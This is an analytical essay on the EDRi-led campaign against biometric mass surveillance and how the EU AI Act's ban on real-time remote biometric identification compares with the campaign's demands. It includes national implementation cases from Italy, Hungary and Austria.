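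The ban was narrow in other ways too. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) identified three main shortcomings. European companies could still sell the prohibited systems abroad, police could still search recorded footage for the faces of protesters, and the ban applied only to law enforcement, not to other purposes such as crowd control. The proposal therefore did not stop shops and stadiums from scanning visitors, although they remained subject to the GDPR.

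Commission officials discussed these choices five days later at a closed workshop with police, regulators, academics and campaigners. Grenoble Alpes University's chair on AI regulation organised it with Microsoft and published a report, *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation* (2021). Participants explained that police in several countries considered the technology useful, and that public order and national security are mainly matters for member states. France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark had argued for keeping the technology available under strict conditions. The Commission therefore let each country decide whether to use the exceptions. Patrick Breyer's *AI proposal* reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, defended the exceptions in her reply to the 40 MEPs by referring to missing children and criminal suspects. Breyer answered that thousands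 of suspects are wanted at any time, so the exceptions could justify permanent scanning.

The EU's data protection authorities made the same objection on 18 June 2021. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021*, they wrote that there would almost always be enough suspects to justify continuous use. They also rejected the distinction between live and later identification, because a system can identify thousands of people within hours and protesters may be just as frightened of a search the next day. They called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces "in any context", which would also bind private companies. For consistency, they wanted to ban large-scale identification online as well.

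The heads of the two bodies partly supported EDRi's most ambitious legal claim. In *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021), they said that live facial recognition "may call into question the essence" of fundamental rights, but not that it always does.

Parliament took up the demand on 6 October 2021, when it adopted a resolution on police use of AI by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. MEPs called for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces. The resolution was not binding, but Reclaim Your Face welcomed it in *Our voices have been heard* as a strong indication of Parliament's position on the AI Act.

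In May 2022 the campaign restated its demand in the proposed law's terms. In an open letter on the site of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign partner, it asked Parliament to prohibit all remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, by private as well as public operators. This was easier to legislate than the paper's original demand, because nobody had to judge whether a system might lead to mass surveillance. But it left out systems that do not identify people, such as lie detectors at borders, so campaigners had to seek separate bans on emotion recognition and on sorting people into groups by their biometric data.

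That month coalition members met MEPs working on the law, including Benifei's fellow lead negotiator, Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group. According to Reclaim Your Face, Tudorache then promised amendments for a more comprehensive ban. In September Renew joined the Social Democrats and Greens in supporting a ban, giving the ban a likely majority in Parliament (Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*).

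The governments' common position of December 2022 kept the police exceptions. The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* reported that Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, after rejecting a late attempt by the centre-right European People's Party to let police use live identification. The vote was on the whole text, so it does not measure support for the ban. Parliament's text, by contrast with the governments' position, prohibited live identification in public spaces without exception, as well as most identification from recordings. It also prohibited emotion recognition by police, at borders, in workplaces and in education.

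By November Parliament's negotiators were considering police exceptions in return for other bans. According to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, the other bans covered building face databases by scraping images from the internet and emotion recognition at work and in education. Governments resisted wider restrictions on the police until the end of the negotiations. At a meeting of ambassadors on 29 November, Denmark wanted to limit any ban to uses that might discriminate against people. The Dutch, Portuguese and Slovak governments also objected to extending the bans to the police, as Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European artificial intelligence regulation* reported.

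Late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks, negotiators reached a deal that allowed police to use remote biometric identification (RBI) in public spaces under certain conditions (Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*). According to Patrick Breyer, several of Parliament's negotiators had earlier met 20 groups from the coalition and promised to reject any deal without a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Benifei, who had co-hosted that meeting, said of the talks that "the effort was worth it". Amnesty International, a campaign partner, called the outcome a devastating global precedent.

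### How much of this was the campaign's doing?

Reclaim Your Face claimed credit for the ban in the Commission's proposal, writing in 2022 that "we managed to include in the draft a mention of a ban". Jakubowska was more cautious in *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), writing that the proposal showed lawmakers were "already listening" to the campaign.

The timing gives this claim some support. The leaked draft regulated biometric identification, campaigners and MEPs protested, and the published proposal then banned one form of it. But the Commission seems to have accepted the idea of a ban before the leak. On 1 April, the 52 organisations that wrote to the justice commissioner thanked the Commission for having so far "agreed with the principle of a ban". The mid-April protests came too late to explain that, though earlier lobbying might.

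The idea of a ban also had other sources. Commission officials had considered a temporary ban in January 2020, before EDRi published its paper. In 2019, San Francisco had barred its police from using facial recognition, and other US cities followed. The EDPS had called for a moratorium in June 2020, five months before the campaign began. EDRi had little influence on the form of the Commission's ban, which was limited to live systems and law enforcement. EDRi never wanted either limit. The workshop report attributed the exceptions to the views of police and the powers of member states. It did cite Reclaim Your Face as an example of the groups that wanted a total ban, so the campaign had at least made that option hard to ignore.

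The regulators' joint opinion is weaker evidence of the campaign's influence than the campaign suggests. EDRi's *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines* described the opinion as echoing EDRi's main critiques. But the opinion's list of features, from faces and gait to DNA and keystrokes, came from an earlier EDPS statement that the organisers had quoted in their citizens' initiative. EDRi may have contributed to the EDPS's move within a year from calling for a moratorium to calling for a general ban, but the authorities supported their position with their own legal reasoning.

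The paper's clearest influence was on Parliament. In the resolution of October 2021, MEPs asked the Commission to establish the ban through legislative and non-legislative means and, if necessary, through infringement proceedings, which are legal action against member states. They also asked it to stop funding programmes likely to lead to mass surveillance. EDRi had made both requests in the paper, listing the legal means in the same order, so the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence. The campaign probably also influenced Parliament's 2023 position, since a lead negotiator promised amendments just after meeting campaign members, though MEPs could also rely on the regulators' opinion.

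The campaign's influence did not extend to the governments, whose view of police use of biometric surveillance prevailed in December 2023. Success in one country did not necessarily help in the EU negotiations. The Portuguese government had withdrawn a plan for video surveillance and facial recognition after campaigners objected, yet Portugal was among the countries that resisted wider restrictions on the police.

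Reclaim Your Face's list of national successes includes both results it helped to bring about and older struggles. In September 2021 Serbia's government withdrew a draft law that would have legalised mass biometric video surveillance. Reclaim Your Face attributed this to international pressure and to a campaign by the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, against thousands of Huawei cameras in Belgrade. SHARE's campaign had lasted two and a half years, so it began well before the paper and the coalition, though Reclaim Your Face could add attention from abroad.

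The fines against Clearview AI are easier to trace to coalition members. In May 2021 one of them, the Greek group Homo Digitalis, complained to Greece's data protection authority on behalf of one of its own members. The authority fined Clearview €20 million in July 2022. Italy's regulator had also fined the company €20 million that March, after complaints from individuals and coalition groups, and ordered it to erase its data on people in Italy. These groups had filed privacy complaints before and might have filed these without a joint campaign. They won under the GDPR, without any new ban, but Clearview was a private company that could not invoke a national policing law.

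## What the AI Act bans, compared with what the paper demanded

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits police from using live biometric identification in public places, but lets each member state permit it for a short list of purposes. Article 5(1)(h) contains the prohibition, which has applied since 2 February 2025. In "Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance", Jakubowska and Naranjo wanted to judge a system by its actual or potential effect on the public. The Act instead bans only uses that meet all four of its conditions.

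### The four conditions

For the ban to apply, the first condition is that the system performs remote biometric identification (RBI) on people who are not actively involved, which excludes unlocking a phone. It also excludes software that flags loitering or guesses emotions without identifying anyone, although EDRi's term "biometric processing" covers both kinds of software.

For the ban to apply, the identification must also happen in real time. This includes identification after a short delay, so police cannot avoid the ban by building in a pause, according to the account of the Commission's February 2025 guidelines in Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The same camera can serve for live and later searches, so whether the ban applies depends on how police use it.

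The ban applies only in physical spaces open to an undetermined number of people, whoever owns them and whether or not entry requires a ticket. Online spaces are therefore excluded, as are border controls. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide for campaigners by Jakubowska, strongly opposes the exclusion of borders and migration detention centres.

Finally, the ban applies only when the purpose is law enforcement, by the authorities or by someone acting on their behalf. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's guidelines exclude businesses that look for criminals on their own initiative. They also exclude searches for missing people in countries that treat such searches as an administrative matter, in which case the GDPR applies instead.

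### What police may still do live

Article 5 allows member states to permit live identification for three purposes:

- a targeted search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or of a genuine present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
- the search for a suspect or convicted offender in one of 16 categories of crime, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years.

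The categories include terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed 32 categories and set a three-year threshold, so the negotiations narrowed this exception.

The exceptions apply only where a member state has passed a law specifying which purposes and crimes it accepts, and a state may accept none. Police then need authorisation for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority. In an emergency they may start without it but must apply within 24 hours, and if refused, they must stop and delete the data. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand, limit the time, area and people concerned, and register the system in an EU database, where police entries are closed to the public. In urgent cases, Article 5(2) lets police register late but does not excuse them from the impact assessment,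 contrary to what EDRi writes.

Article 5(2) also says that police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". The paper never settled whether a search for one person in a crowd is targeted. The Act treats it as targeted because police are looking for a particular person. EDRi argues from this wording that police can only "confirm" an identity they already know, which would rule out fishing expeditions, and that a scan of a public space can never be targeted. The first argument is plausible, but the second would leave the exceptions with nothing to permit, so a court is unlikely to accept it.

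### Searching recorded footage

The Act classes post RBI, the search of recorded material, as high-risk rather than banning it. Under Article 26(10), police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, and they can ask afterwards even if there was no emergency. They need no authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. Any criminal offence qualifies, since Article 26(10) has no list of offences and no sentence threshold.

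The AI Act prohibits untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat of a crime or a specific missing person. Police also may not rely on a biometric match alone to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

Even these safeguards are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026). The postponement almost certainly covers Article 26(10), because it is among the duties that the Act's chapter on high-risk systems places on organisations using them. The ban on live identification and the conditions for its exceptions are in a different chapter and continue to apply.

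Until December 2027, police searches of recordings depend on national law and on the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), which sets no 48-hour deadline. EDRi's guide, written two years before the delay, calls post RBI "de-facto banned" until member states update their laws to meet the Act's conditions. But Article 26(10) imposes no such ban because, unlike Article 5, it requires no enabling law. A police force without a clear legal basis may well be violating the LED rather than the Act.

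### Related bans

Three other prohibitions in Article 5 concern biometrics. Nobody may use AI to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or from CCTV, as Clearview AI did. Employers and schools may not use emotion recognition, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation, although police may label and filter lawfully acquired data.

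The AI Act allows police and border guards to use emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, so it would not ban a lie detector like iBorderCtrl.

### Demand and law side by side

| | EDRi's 2020 paper | AI Act, Article 5(1)(h) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Police, other public bodies and companies | Police and those acting for them |
| Live or recorded | Both | Live only |
| Online or physical | Both | Physical only |
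| Borders | Included | Excluded |
| Exceptions | None for mass surveillance; targeted checks allowed with strict safeguards | Victims and missing people, serious threats, and suspects in 16 categories of crime, if national law permits |
| Duration | Indefinite | No end date, but a member state can adopt the exceptions at any time |

### A football crowd, scanned today or tomorrow

The paper's example of a football crowd shows how far the Act is from EDRi's demand. Suppose the police put cameras at the turnstiles, and their watchlist contains one man wanted for murder and 200 people banned from stadiums.

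On the most natural reading of the paper, this is mass surveillance, and EDRi would ban it whoever is on the list.

A stadium counts as publicly accessible even if people have to buy a ticket, so the scan meets all four conditions in Article 5. In a country without a law allowing such scans, the police may not run it even to find the murder suspect. In a country that has adopted the exception for suspects, they could get permission to look for him if they had reason to expect him at the match. They would have to remove the other 200 names, because breaking a stadium ban is not among the 16 categories of crime the exception covers. The Act would therefore limit whom the police could look for, but the cameras would still scan every spectator, which is what EDRi objected to.

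If the police only record the match and run the face-matching software on the footage the next day, Article 5 no longer applies. Once Article 26(10) takes effect, they will be able to search for somebody who threw a flare and injured another spectator, and they may need no authorisation if they do not yet know who it was. They could not search for all 200 banned fans without a link to an offence. The software may still analyse the face of everyone in the footage, so for most spectators the main difference is that this happens a day later.

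Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas make this objection in Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024). They argue that searching recordings can be more intrusive than live scanning, because police have more material and more time, and that people may stay away from an event if the authorities could identify them months later. The EU's data protection authorities had raised the same concern in 2021. Live scanning is arguably worse because officers can stop somebody on the spot, as they stopped Shaun Thompson in London. That justifies stricter rules for live use, but it doesn't justify such weak rules for recordings.

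If the football club runs the cameras to keep out banned fans, and not on behalf of the police, neither rule applies.

### Are private uses already prohibited?

EDRi claims in its guide that the Act already prohibits RBI by anyone other than the police, from local councils to supermarkets. But later in the guide, EDRi correctly says that the Act "does not ban" live use by these actors.

EDRi concludes that the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR can never justify remote biometric identification. It relies on recital 39, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, which notes that national data protection authorities have already prohibited some non-police uses under Article 9. But the sentence before the one EDRi quotes describes the GDPR's prohibition as "subject to limited exceptions". Decisions against particular systems do not abolish those exceptions, and a recital cannot do so. Article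 5 of the AI Act leaves Article 9 unchanged. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's guidelines also treat crime detection by private bodies as high-risk rather than prohibited.

Denmark's law on scanning football spectators is an awkward counterexample for EDRi. Most shops would struggle to find a valid exception, and regulators have been strict with them. But campaigners still have to challenge such systems one at a time, and EDRi wanted a ban so that they wouldn't have to.

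### Does the ban restrain police or give them a template?

EDRi warned in 2024 that the exceptions could legitimise live facial recognition, which it said no EU country had ever explicitly allowed. The Danish rules show that claim was too broad, though it may have been true of police use. EDRi also objects that governments can avoid the ban by invoking national security, which the Act exempts entirely.

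Governments defended the exceptions as narrow and necessary for cases such as abducted children and terrorist attacks. Independent lawyers disagree about how narrow they are. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, concludes that the overlapping requirements leave very little room for live use. Giannini and Tas, in an article subtitled "Much ado about nothing?", call the exceptions vague. Countries define the 16 categories of crime differently, so the same scan could be legal in one and illegal in another. It is also unclear who the "specifically targeted individual" is when police are trying to stop an attack by someone they haven't identified.

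Giannini and Tas worry most that the Act might let police bypass the Law Enforcement Directive (LED). The EU's data protection authorities hold that police need a specific and foreseeable legal basis to use biometric data, and that a country cannot provide one by copying the LED's general clause into national law. Because Article 5 of the Act takes precedence over that clause, Giannini and Tas argue, live scanning might become possible without a specific legal basis. They acknowledge that national legislation can solve this. Since Article 5 requires such legislation before police can use any exception, the risk seems small, and the more realistic danger is that governments will pass the legislation.

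#### Italy

In April 2021, Italy's data protection authority declared a police system called SARI Real Time unlawful. The system would have compared passers-by with a database of up to 10,000 faces, which the authority considered indiscriminate mass surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Real time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority*. Police continued to use SARI on recorded images, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026).

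In June 2026 the Italian government presented a draft decree to bring national law into line with the AI Act. The part on live identification mostly repeated the Act's exceptions. A more contentious clause allowed AI cameras at stadiums and large gatherings to record and store biometric data for seven days, in case somebody committed a crime (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Hi-tech rules*). The government argued that collecting the data and recognising people were separate steps. The data protection authority replied in July that automatic biometric processing of everyone present did not seem compatible with Article 26(10), which allows only targeted searches (noze).

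Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, then said the decree risked allowing the mass collection of biometric data (Magenta, *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson called the Act's rule "a clear prohibition". The Commission's warning concerned live identification, but the disputed clause covered recordings. Government sources promised that Italy would respect the Act, and a parliamentary committee postponed its vote (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue*, 2026).

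The government changed the clause before it approved the decree on 4 August. According to Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, police may now keep ordinary footage for seven days but may process it biometrically only if a crime occurs, and only to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect. That is stricter than Article 26(10), which also lets police search for an unknown suspect.

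Police must ask a public prosecutor to authorise live scanning meant to prevent threats or find missing people and victims. Under the approved draft, as described in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*, the authorisation must define the area and the people sought, and it lasts for up to 15 days, with one possible extension of another 15. Police must delete data they collect without authorisation, except data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The data protection authority had asked the government to define this exception in law, but the draft only referred to existing police data rules.

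The choice of a prosecutor is also open to challenge. Prosecutors belong to the judiciary in Italy, so they may qualify as the judicial authority that Article 5 requires. Some members of the governing majority wanted a judge instead. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in an Estonian case that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to phone records. It is uncertain whether this reasoning applies to preventive scanning, where there may be no investigation yet.

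The decree came into force on 30 September 2026 (NT+ Diritto, *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, 2026). The next day, a trade press article announced that the technology was live (McConvey, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, 2026). The change in the law is well documented, but a first deployment is not.

Italy partly confirms EDRi's prediction. Five years after the regulator blocked live scanning, a law modelled on the Act's exceptions allows police to use it. But Italy could have passed such a law without the Act, perhaps with fewer limits. The Act also gave the regulator grounds to object to the stadium clause, which the government then rewrote.

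#### Hungary and Austria

The delay to Article 26(10) could matter in cases like Hungary's. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament changed the law on assemblies to let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending a banned march was a petty offence, punishable by a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

Petty offences are not among the Act's 16 categories of crime, so identifying marchers live would breach Article 5. Article 5 does not apply if police compare photographs with a database afterwards. Article 26(10) would probably prohibit that search, because Hungarian law does not treat a petty offence as a crime, but Article 26(10) will not apply until December 2027. Marchers would also have a strong claim under human rights law, though only after the event, because their case resembles that of Nikolay Glukhin, the Moscow protester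 who won at the European Court of Human Rights.

Austria's data protection authority decided in 2026 that face matching by the police lacked a legal basis. This objection rests on law older than the AI Act, and it would no longer apply if parliament passed a law authorising the practice.

### EDRi's position after the Act

In its 2024 guide, EDRi still wants to end all remote biometric identification (RBI) in public spaces, but it now directs the demand mainly at national parliaments. Article 5(5) of the Act allows them to pass stricter rules, and EDRi has drafted a one-sentence ban on all RBI for them to adopt. It was most hopeful about Germany and Austria, whose governments had criticised live identification during the negotiations. Austria had called the exceptions too far-reaching.

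Where a full ban is out of reach, EDRi advises campaigners to block or delay enabling laws, because police cannot legally use live biometric identification without one. If a government goes ahead, EDRi says campaigners should press it to raise the sentence threshold from four years to six, remove crimes such as sabotage and drug trafficking from the list, and require a judge's approval even in emergencies. EDRi also recommends complaints to regulators and court cases based on the Law Enforcement Directive, because a national law that meets the AI Act's conditions can still violate fundamental rights.

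EDRi values the Act because it treats some uses of AI as incompatible with a democratic society, a principle that industry and conservative politicians had resisted. But EDRi recognises that its campaign has become harder, because it may have to fight over as many as 27 national laws instead of one EU law.
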